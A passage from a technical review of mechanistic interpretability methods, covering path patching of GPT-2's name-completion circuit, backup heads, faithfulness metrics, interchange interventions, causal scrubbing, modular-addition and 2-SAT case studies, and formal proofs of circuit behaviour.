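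Path patching shows that a head matters to a receiver but not what the head does, so the researchers checked each role separately. The Name Movers' attention weight on "Mary" averaged 0.59, which suggested that these heads copy the name. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

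Wang and colleagues also investigated how the S-Inhibition Heads identify the name to avoid. The heads could transmit the name itself or the position where it first occurred. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both of these signals had changed. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
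|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random other name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The two names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone made the model prefer "John". Inverting both signals made it prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads therefore send both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect. Their attention maps could not have separated the two signals, because the heads attend to the second "John" and not to the position they encode.

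The account also predicts that repeating "Mary" will cause errors if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. These results support the proposed procedure, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit.

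The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. The account therefore describes how the 26 heads move information between tokens but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### Restoring one part or corrupting one part

Whether a patch detects a component can depend on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. In an OR arrangement, C works if either A or B is clean, while in an AND arrangement both must be clean. The table gives 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not.

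| Run | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | Corrupted | Clean | 1 | 0 |

Restoring A tests whether it is sufficient. This raises the result from 0 to 1 under OR, but leaves it at 0 under AND because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A tests whether it is necessary. This lowers the result from 1 to 0 under AND, but leaves it at 1 under OR because B is still clean. The same is true of B, so restoring one component at a time misses both parts of an AND, and corrupting one at a time misses both parts of an OR.

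The recovery rule for text-to-SQL models uses only the first direction. If the mechanism needs clean values at two places at once, a model that has the mechanism still fails the rule.

Components in a real network rarely behave like perfect logic gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far the two directions disagree with an interaction term:

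$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{one corrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

The four values are the outputs of the four runs in the table. For the OR arrangement, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the AND arrangement it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The interaction is zero when the component and the rest of the model add their effects. The effect found by corrupting a component always equals the effect found by restoring it plus the interaction.

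The size of the disagreement depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by their effect in each direction. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. When it contained three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts keep the interaction small because their activations differ less.

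Patching in only one direction would have missed part of the circuit. Corrupting one head at a time gives the Backup Name Movers low scores because they interact negatively with the rest of the model, as in the OR example. Restoring one head at a time gives the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads scores near zero because their signals matter only when other heads are also active.

### Backup heads

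Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about the names in the current sentence but keeps what the sentences have in common.

An evaluator who tests the rule "the Name Movers must supply the answer" in this way would conclude that the model doesn't need them and might fail the model. But in the intact model, these heads contribute most to the correct answer. Other heads change what they do when the Name Movers are removed. Path patching on the damaged model found eight heads that now did much of the Name Movers' work. Four had behaved much like Name Movers even before the removal, but the others were more varied, and one had mainly copied the wrong name. The Negative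 Name Movers also reduced the model's preference for "Mary" less than before, and one of them began to increase it.

Removing these heads therefore tests whether the model can do the task without them, but the rule is about whether the intact model uses them. Path patching to the final residual stream is a better test of the rule because it freezes the other heads, so the backup heads can't compensate.

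Other models compensate too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall and found that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%, at which a component that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect compensation for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B on ordinary text. Removing one component will therefore often understate its role without hiding it completely, but a rule with a fixed threshold could still fail the model because of this compensation.

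Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. Both did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, they found some for which the circuit's logit difference was up to 3.09 away from the model's, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

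Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another sign that heads outside the circuit matter. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by at least 4.7. Corrupting the other 118 heads as well therefore raised the logit difference by about 1. Scores for individual heads cannot predict this result, because it depends on how the groups act together.

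### How the method changes the faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues report that the circuit is 87% faithful. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. A simpler circuit, built without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it did much worse on the completeness test.

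Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied how they measured it.

| Change in the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
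| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that name "John" first instead of "Mary" | Higher |

The first change is the most worrying because Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections at particular positions, so ablating the connections outside it tests their claim most closely. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so the circuit fails to reproduce some influence that weakens this effect in the full model.

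The order of averaging also affects the score. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores with the second.

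Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Although the circuit's average faithfulness was 87%, it did not match the model on many individual sentences. This is a problem for a proposal that scores each example separately, because the circuit may not account for the example being scored.

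Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Setting it to an average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. They confirmed this on a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of tokens. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only when it is tested by zeroing. A certified score for a circuit, discussed in a later section, would likewise apply only to the interventions and inputs specified in its statement.

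The choice of corruption also affects which heads a search finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with "Mary" or adding random noise to its vector, then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many of the main heads in each class they detected using the answer's probability as the measure.

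| Corruption | Name Movers | Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition | Negative Name Movers | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Random noise | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Every detected head belonged to the published circuit, but both searches missed most of the Name Movers, which have the largest direct effect on the answer. When Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference instead of probability, they found one Name Mover, three S-Inhibition Heads and both Negative Name Movers with either corruption, so part of the disagreement came from the metric.

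Noise can also reverse the apparent role of a head. One of the weaker Duplicate Token Heads seemed to harm performance when Zhang and Nanda used noise, although earlier evidence indicated that it helps. On ordinary sentences, this head attends from the second "John" to the first. The noise largely destroyed this pattern, so the patch was testing a head that no longer worked normally. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference and replacing the name instead of adding noise, because replacement keeps the corrupted sentence similar to those the model can process.

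### Whether a head's effect survives a change in another head

Suppose patching shows that replacing head B's output lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Explanations of circuits often reuse that number on the assumption that B has the same effect after an earlier head A has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time cannot in general test this assumption.

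Their direct test needs four runs. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when A outputs $u$ and B outputs $v$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. The contrast is

$$T(u,v) = \underbrace{Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)}_{\text{effect of B after A changes}} - \underbrace{\bigl(Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\bigr)}_{\text{effect of B while A is clean}}.$$

The following numbers are an illustration.

| Run | Head A | Head B | Logit difference |
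|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(0,0)$ | Clean | Clean | 3.0 |
| $Y(0,v)$ | Clean | Replaced | 2.5 |
| $Y(u,0)$ | Replaced | Held at its clean output | 2.0 |
| $Y(u,v)$ | Replaced | Replaced | 1.9 |

Replacing B lowers the logit difference by 0.5 when A is clean (from 3.0 to 2.5), but by only 0.1 once A has changed (from 2.0 to 1.9). The contrast is (1.9 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 3.0) = 0.4, so B's effect in the clean run was a poor guide to its effect in the altered one.

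Patching B alone gives the first two values. Patching A alone usually gives neither of the other two, because B recomputes its output from the changed input. The experimenter also has to set B's output, once to its clean value and once to the replacement.

Two explanations can agree on every single-head patch and still differ when both heads are patched. Suppose the numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the outputs of heads A and B, both are 0 in the clean run, and B normally copies A, so $b = a$. One explanation predicts a logit difference, and a rival adds the term $a(b-a)$ to it. If the experimenter sets $a$ to 2, $b$ also becomes 2 because B copies A, so the extra term is 2 × 0 = 0. If the experimenter sets $b$ to 5 and leaves $a$ at 0, the term is also 0. The explanations differ only if the experimenter sets both. With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, they differ by 2 × 3 = 6.

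Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-head patches leave undetermined if the explanation can be any cubic polynomial of the heads' outputs. With two heads, such a polynomial has 10 independent coefficients, and the patches can fix at most 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five heads, the patches fix 16 of 56, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. These percentages apply to idealised connections where one head's output is a straight-line function of another's. They are not estimates for a real transformer, because single-head patches miss no polynomial term on an idealised softmax connection.

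In recorded activations from GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching one attention layer at a time always detected at least some effect from every cubic term, but it gave weaker evidence than patching both layers together. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large, in mean square, when the researchers patched both layers.

They then applied the four-run test to the name-completion circuit, with S-Inhibition Heads as A and Name Movers as B. They paired each of the four S-Inhibition Heads with each of the three Name Movers on three sentences, and kept 31 of the 36 resulting runs. Each run covered 256 pairs of replacement outputs. In the median run, the contrast was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, measured as a root mean square over those pairs. The effect of a Name Mover therefore carried over closely on average. The error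 could be larger for individual pairs, with a maximum of 17.4% in a typical run.

According to Wang and colleagues, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues set the Name Movers' outputs directly, which blocks that route, so they tested only whether the two groups' outputs add up in the final score. Their nearly additive result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because those interactions are between one head and everything else that changes with the prompt.

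Kadu and colleagues also preregistered a replication on 24 new sentences from eight templates. The contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effect, and all eight templates met both limits. However, they had chosen the limits after seeing the first results, and the first was easy to meet because 0.10 logits is more than ten times the original median of 0.007. The second was stricter but still allowed an error of about 6.5% of the typical effect, because the range was about 6.5 times as large as that effect.

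The comparison with control heads remains unresolved. The controls were four heads with no known role in the task, all in the first four layers, paired with the same Name Movers. For a valid comparison, at least 90% of the contrasts in each group had to exceed ten times the numerical noise of the computation. All 281 contrasts from the circuit did, but only 111 of the 268 from the controls did. Kadu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the circuit's contrasts are larger, and they still classify the whole result as exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are several layers earlier than the S-Inhibition Heads.

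Kadu and colleagues tested whether a cubic model fitted to the single-head patches could predict the rest, which would let an evaluator avoid the extra runs. The model's median error in predicting the contrast was 7.45 logits, while guessing zero would have given an error of 0.010.

### If-then rules in newer models

The name-completion procedure is stored in GPT-2's weights. Users of current models often state a rule in the prompt instead, and an evaluator may want to know whether the model applies it. *Test, then Route*, from August 2026, examines this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt gives a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number.

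A state inside the model could represent either whether the number is greater than 5 or the answer word ("dog"). Under one fixed rule, the two always change together, so the study also uses prompts with the two answers swapped to separate them. The run that receives the patch has the standard rule and a number above 5, so without the patch the model answers "dog".

| Prompt that supplies the patch | Its own answer | Result if the state carries the condition | Result if it carries the answer word |
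|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number 5 or below | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 5 or below | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows give opposite predictions. In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, the effect of patching the last token in layers 20 to 22 depended on the condition. A patch from the second prompt never changed the answer, and one from the third changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the effect depended on the answer word.

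The study counts a change only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. This label-mass gate screens out destructive patches. If a patch leaves "dog" with a probability of 0.1% and "cat" with 0.2%, a simple comparison would record a switch to "cat", but the gate rejects it. With the gate in place, random vectors of matched size changed the answer only about 2% of the time. The gate cannot detect a patch that damages the computation but still leaves "dog" and "cat" as likely words. To check for such damage, the study also patched in states from unrelated examples, which changed the answer about 4% of the time.

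The researchers repeated the test in six languages on all three models and set their criteria beforehand. At the selected layer, patches from the third prompt had to change the answer at least 60% of the time, and patches from the second at most 20%. The models met both criteria in 17 of the 18 model-language combinations. Qwen3-8B in Tamil reached only 57% on the first criterion but passed at a slightly earlier layer. The same band of layers appeared in Gemma-3-4B with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and with three possible answers.

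These results strongly support the claim that the state is not yet the answer word, but they do not fully establish that it is a truth value. A state that carried the number would produce the same pattern, because the model could apply the receiving prompt's rule to that number. The researchers give two arguments against this explanation. Patching the position of the number had no effect by layer 20, and a learned direction for the truth value recovered 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. A patch between prompts with different thresholds, which the researchers did not run, would be more decisive. For example, the number 4 meets a source prompt's condition of being greater than 3 but fails the receiving prompt's condition of being greater than 5.

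They found no comparable separate component for choosing the answer word. A learned direction switched the answer perfectly between "dog" and "cat" but had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". A later section examines this kind of failure. Patching the attention heads showed another interaction. In Gemma-3-12B, replacing all the heads in the relevant layers recovered only 9% of the effect, while replacing a selected group of ten recovered 58%. The contributions of the full set largely cancelled out, so an evaluator who patched only the full set would have missed the smaller group's effect.

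*Test, then Route* also looked for the name-completion heads in Gemma-3-4B. The strongest head recovered only 27% of the effect, and three of the top ten showed no sign of copying names. The effect is spread across more heads than in GPT-2 small on the same task, so a model could fail a rule that requires a few dominant Name Movers even if it completes the sentences correctly using a different arrangement of heads.

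## Testing a whole algorithm: brackets, modular addition and 2-SAT

The if-then experiment distinguished two accounts of one state by using prompts for which the accounts predicted different answers. To test a procedure claim, the most demanding kind of rule, researchers must do this for every step of an algorithm. So far they have managed it mainly in small networks trained on tasks with a known solution.

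### Swapping a variable and predicting the answer

The basic tool is the interchange intervention, a patch whose result the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues have developed it since 2021 as part of causal abstraction. In this framework, an algorithm is a valid description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change to the network's activations. The test has five steps.

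1. Write down the algorithm, with a name for each intermediate result.
2. Map each of these variables to a place in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and position.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work through the algorithm on the base, but give one variable its value from the source. The result is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the base and overwrite the matching activation with its value from the source.
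5. Compare the network's answer with the prediction.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. The base input is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and the source input is 7 + 1 + 5 = 13. The partial sum is 5 in the base and 8 in the source, so if the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's must raise the answer by 3, to 12. If the patched activations held something other than the partial sum, the answer would be different.

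| What the patched activation carries | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | (7 + 1) + 4 | 12 |
| $a$ alone | 7 + 3 + 4 | 14 |
| $b+c$ | 2 + (1 + 5) | 8 |
| The whole sum | 7 + 1 + 5 | 13 |
| Nothing relevant | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |

A test that asked only whether the patch changed the answer would pass the first four rows. The interchange test passes only the first. Researchers repeat it on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

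$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the network's answer matches the prediction}}{\text{all pairs tested}}.$$

The choice of pairs affects this score. If the source were 1 + 4 + 5, the partial sum would be 5 in both inputs and the predicted answer would stay at 9, so an irrelevant activation would pass too. The evaluator should exclude such pairs or report them separately. Even random networks can pass if the mapping in step 2 is flexible enough, as the next section explains. According to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), the score is also limited because it compares final answers and does not directly check whether the internal states match the algorithm's variables.

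### Causal scrubbing on a bracket checker

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces many activations at once. If the hypothesis is that a head conveys only whether the input passes some test, then substituting the head's output from any other input with the same result should work just as well. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from any random input. After making all the replacements, the experimenter measures how much of the performance remains.

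The researchers applied it to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The transformer was 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings. They hypothesized that a head in the first layer computes, at each position, the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string. In a balanced string, this share must be exactly half for the whole string (the count test) and at most half from every position onwards (the horizon test). The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because its last bracket opens and nothing closes it. They also hypothesized that two later heads output the result of the count test and a third outputs the result of the horizon test.

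The table compares versions of this hypothesis. The loss penalizes the model for giving the correct label a low probability, and "loss recovered" rescales it so that the original model scores 100% and shuffled labels score 0%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two heads report the count test, a third the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: like A, but the two heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
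| C: like B, and the two heads rely on the first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D: like B, and the third head combines a separate horizon result from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: like D, with a more accurate formula for the shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F: E combined with a slightly more specific C | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The improvement from A to B is good evidence that the two heads check the first bracket. But A's 88% did not reveal that anything was missing, because its simpler test is highly correlated with the one the heads perform. C's 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers still recovered 84% when they gave the first-layer head a random string, as if it were irrelevant to the two later heads.

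The baseline makes every row look better than it should. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. That is better than D, E and F, and only slightly worse than A and C. The researchers acknowledge that F does worse than a constant guess, but still consider it meaningful because the network is so confident that each error adds a lot to the loss. F's accuracy of 82% is higher than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

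A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it should not normally score higher. Yet D's recovery rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers added claims about which components supply the input at each position. The new version drew those components from different strings, which diluted signals of imbalance that D left out. The researchers did not accept this as a real improvement and suggested letting an adversary choose among the replacements a hypothesis allows, so that a hypothesis cannot benefit from a lucky way of sampling.

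### Two ways to add on a circle

The bracket hypotheses were all versions of one algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two rival algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks add numbers modulo 59, and both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as 10 o'clock plus three hours gives 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and determines which slice of the circle contains it. The midpoint doesn't identify the sum when the numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

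If $w$ is the angle that represents one step, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The clock algorithm always scores the correct answer highest, and so does the pizza algorithm unless its extra factor is zero. On the 12-hour dial, the clock algorithm always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 1 for 4 + 4, about 0.71 for 7 + 4 and 0 for 7 + 1. We can therefore tell the algorithms apart by how the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$, but not by accuracy.

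Zhong and colleagues compared a network with normal attention to one whose attention weights they had fixed to be equal. Both were fully accurate and had almost perfectly circular embeddings.

| Measurement | Normal attention | Equal attention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% | High for pizza |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 | Low for pizza |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 100% | 91.4% | Pizza fails at certain values of $a-b$ |

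Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two numbers' vectors affect the output in the same way. The effects should match in the pizza algorithm, which averages the vectors, but not in the clock algorithm, which multiplies their entries. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies when $a-b$ is fixed. All three results suggest that models with normal attention use the clock algorithm and models with equal attention use the pizza algorithm.

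Testing only the clock hypothesis could have been misleading. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the equal-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, while the pizza formula explained 99%. Without the pizza result, 75% might have looked like a reasonable fit.

Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one method, in which each neuron responds to a range of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the network combines several circles until one answer stands out. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two published networks and found the same pizza-like disc in the first layer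 of neurons in both. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They also calculated the two measurements for many more networks and found that neither always separates networks with normal attention from those with equal attention.

That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with normal attention might sometimes learn the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves rate the difference in gradient symmetricity between the two types of network as very strong. The two types tend to treat their inputs differently, but whether this amounts to a different algorithm is an open question. A rule that requires a network to "add angles" would have to specify the level of detail at which it applies.

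### Four axioms for a 2-SAT solver

Palumbo and colleagues compare the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Their two-block transformer solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula whose clauses each join two terms with "or" can be true. For example, $(p \lor q) \land (\neg p \lor r)$ is satisfiable because it is true whenever $q$ and $r$ are both true. The transformer correctly classified 99.76% of formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

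Attention maps show that, at the second term of each clause, the first block's head attends mainly to that term and the one before it, which gathers the clause into one position. From this, the researchers inferred that the block parses the formula into a list of clauses. The attention pattern was enough for this inference because the block's task is to bring information together.

The second block determines whether the clauses are compatible. Its attention reads the clause positions, but the direct effect of attention on the answer hardly varied between formulas. The MLP makes the decision, so an attention map does not show it. In the MLP, 34 neurons respond when particular assignments of true and false satisfy the formula. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can test them all in parallel and answer "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

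To check this interpretation, Palumbo and colleagues need two translations. One converts a network state into the algorithm's variables, such as a list of clauses, and the other converts those variables back. Their four axioms are as follows.

1. **Prefix equivalence:** after each step, the translated network state matches the result of running the algorithm from the start.
2. **Component equivalence:** each step of the algorithm, starting from the network's own translated state, gives the network's next translated state.
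3. **Prefix replaceability:** if the algorithm performs all the steps up to some point and the network finishes the computation, the answer stays the same.
4. **Component replaceability:** if the algorithm performs only one of the steps, the answer stays the same.

Each axiom may fail on a small share of inputs, $\epsilon$. The first and third axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate, so three steps that each fail on 5% of inputs could together fail on up to 15%.

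The researchers tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any assignment from a certain list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also make a neuron less active. The error rates are upper confidence limits.

| Part of the network | Translated states differ | Answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First block | Less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
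| 34 neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description preserves the answer better but describes the neurons less accurately, so a test that compared only answers would have ranked it higher. The decision trees' 18.2% error rate is less serious than it seems, because a mismatch in any of the 34 neurons counts as an error. If the neurons' errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.6% per neuron.

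The results also depend on how the researchers translate between the network's activations and their description of it. For the first block, they treat a clause as the same whichever term comes first. If the order had to match, the error would rise from almost zero to 84.9%. For the neurons, they count an activation above 0.5 as "true" but write "true" back into the network as 2. Without this amplification, replacement changes 24.9% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple description. The network may therefore rely on differences in activation strength that a true-or-false description omits.

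The same problem arose with an earlier interpretation of a modular addition network, which describes a version of the clock algorithm. The interpretation matched the network perfectly when two intermediate states counted as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When the values of the second step were instead rounded to one decimal place, the states never matched.

The evidence for logical procedures is less complete in larger models. *A Implies B*, a study of short propositional-logic problems in Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, uses patching to identify groups of attention heads that locate the relevant rule, move it, process the facts and select the answer. This is good evidence of what those heads contribute, but the study does not replace each of the model's steps with a step of a written algorithm, as the 2-SAT tests do. It therefore supports claims about where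 each step happens better than a claim about the whole procedure.

### What a formal proof adds and costs

All these tests use a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretations to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to.

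The simplest proof is to run the network on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that the network's output combines a few separate paths. If the network is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on inputs that mix those numbers. Even shorter proofs rely on the description of the attention head and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

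| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the description of the attention head | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 28.3% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy. A low guarantee does not refute an interpretation, because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained. Small errors tend to cancel out in practice, but unless the researchers can explain why, the proof must assume they add up.

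A high guaranteed accuracy does not always support a mechanistic claim, because running every input proves the accuracy without explaining how the network works. A short proof that relies on the proposed mechanism and still guarantees high accuracy is evidence for that mechanism. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks that fitted the description of the mechanism more closely.

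These proofs had to be written by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes activations in many layers using one shared set of features. On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a close relative of the model in the SQL experiment, the method gave informative guarantees for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

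Other methods certify a circuit instead of a model's accuracy. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They can also prove this for every value that the components outside the circuit could take on such a region. The second proof addresses the problem with the name-completion circuit, whose faithfulness score depended on the replacement values. Their experiments used image models, and tiny changes to the input broke the circuits found by sampling. The guarantees apply only to the stated region and margin of error.

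Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for attention. They can certify, for example, that the most-attended tokens stay the same when the input changes slightly. Such a certificate extends a claim about an attention map to similar inputs, but it does not show that the attention affects the answer.

Scale is still the main obstacle. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied simplified networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. They proved limits on how much these can differ from the original when words in the input are replaced with synonyms, but had to treat each layer separately because the software cannot yet handle a full model. In one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive these replacements.

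### Why the algorithm has to be known

An interchange test needs a prediction, so it requires an algorithm with defined intermediate results. Brackets, modular addition and 2-SAT all have short, exact solutions, so researchers can calculate what each step should produce, which nobody can do for writing a good summary. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) recommends going further and testing methods on networks whose circuits are known by construction.

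A network may solve a task with a different algorithm from the one researchers already know. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and the others used methods that the researchers had not fully worked out. A network that fails a test of the clock algorithm may therefore still solve the task reliably in another way.

The schema rule for SQL is specific enough for an interchange test. Suppose the model finds the position of the matching column in the schema and then copies the name at that position. In the base prompt, the question is about "cost" and the schema lists "price" and "weight", so the answer is "price". In the source prompt, the question is about "years" and the schema lists "name" and "age", so the answer is "age", the second column. Patching the position from the source run into the base run should make the model answer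 "weight", the second column of the base schema. If the patched state contained the column name instead, the answer would be "age". A model that had only memorised which name goes with "cost" or "years" would not be expected to answer "weight". Failing this test would count against the position-and-copy algorithm, but not necessarily against the schema rule, because the model could look up the column in another way.

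## Passing tests without the claimed mechanism

An interchange test needs a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network. A language model can spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often train the mapping instead of choosing a place by hand. The usual method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, which rewrites a state in new coordinates. The experimenter takes the chosen coordinates from the source, keeps the rest from the base, and converts the result back into a state:

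$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{\text{chosen}},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

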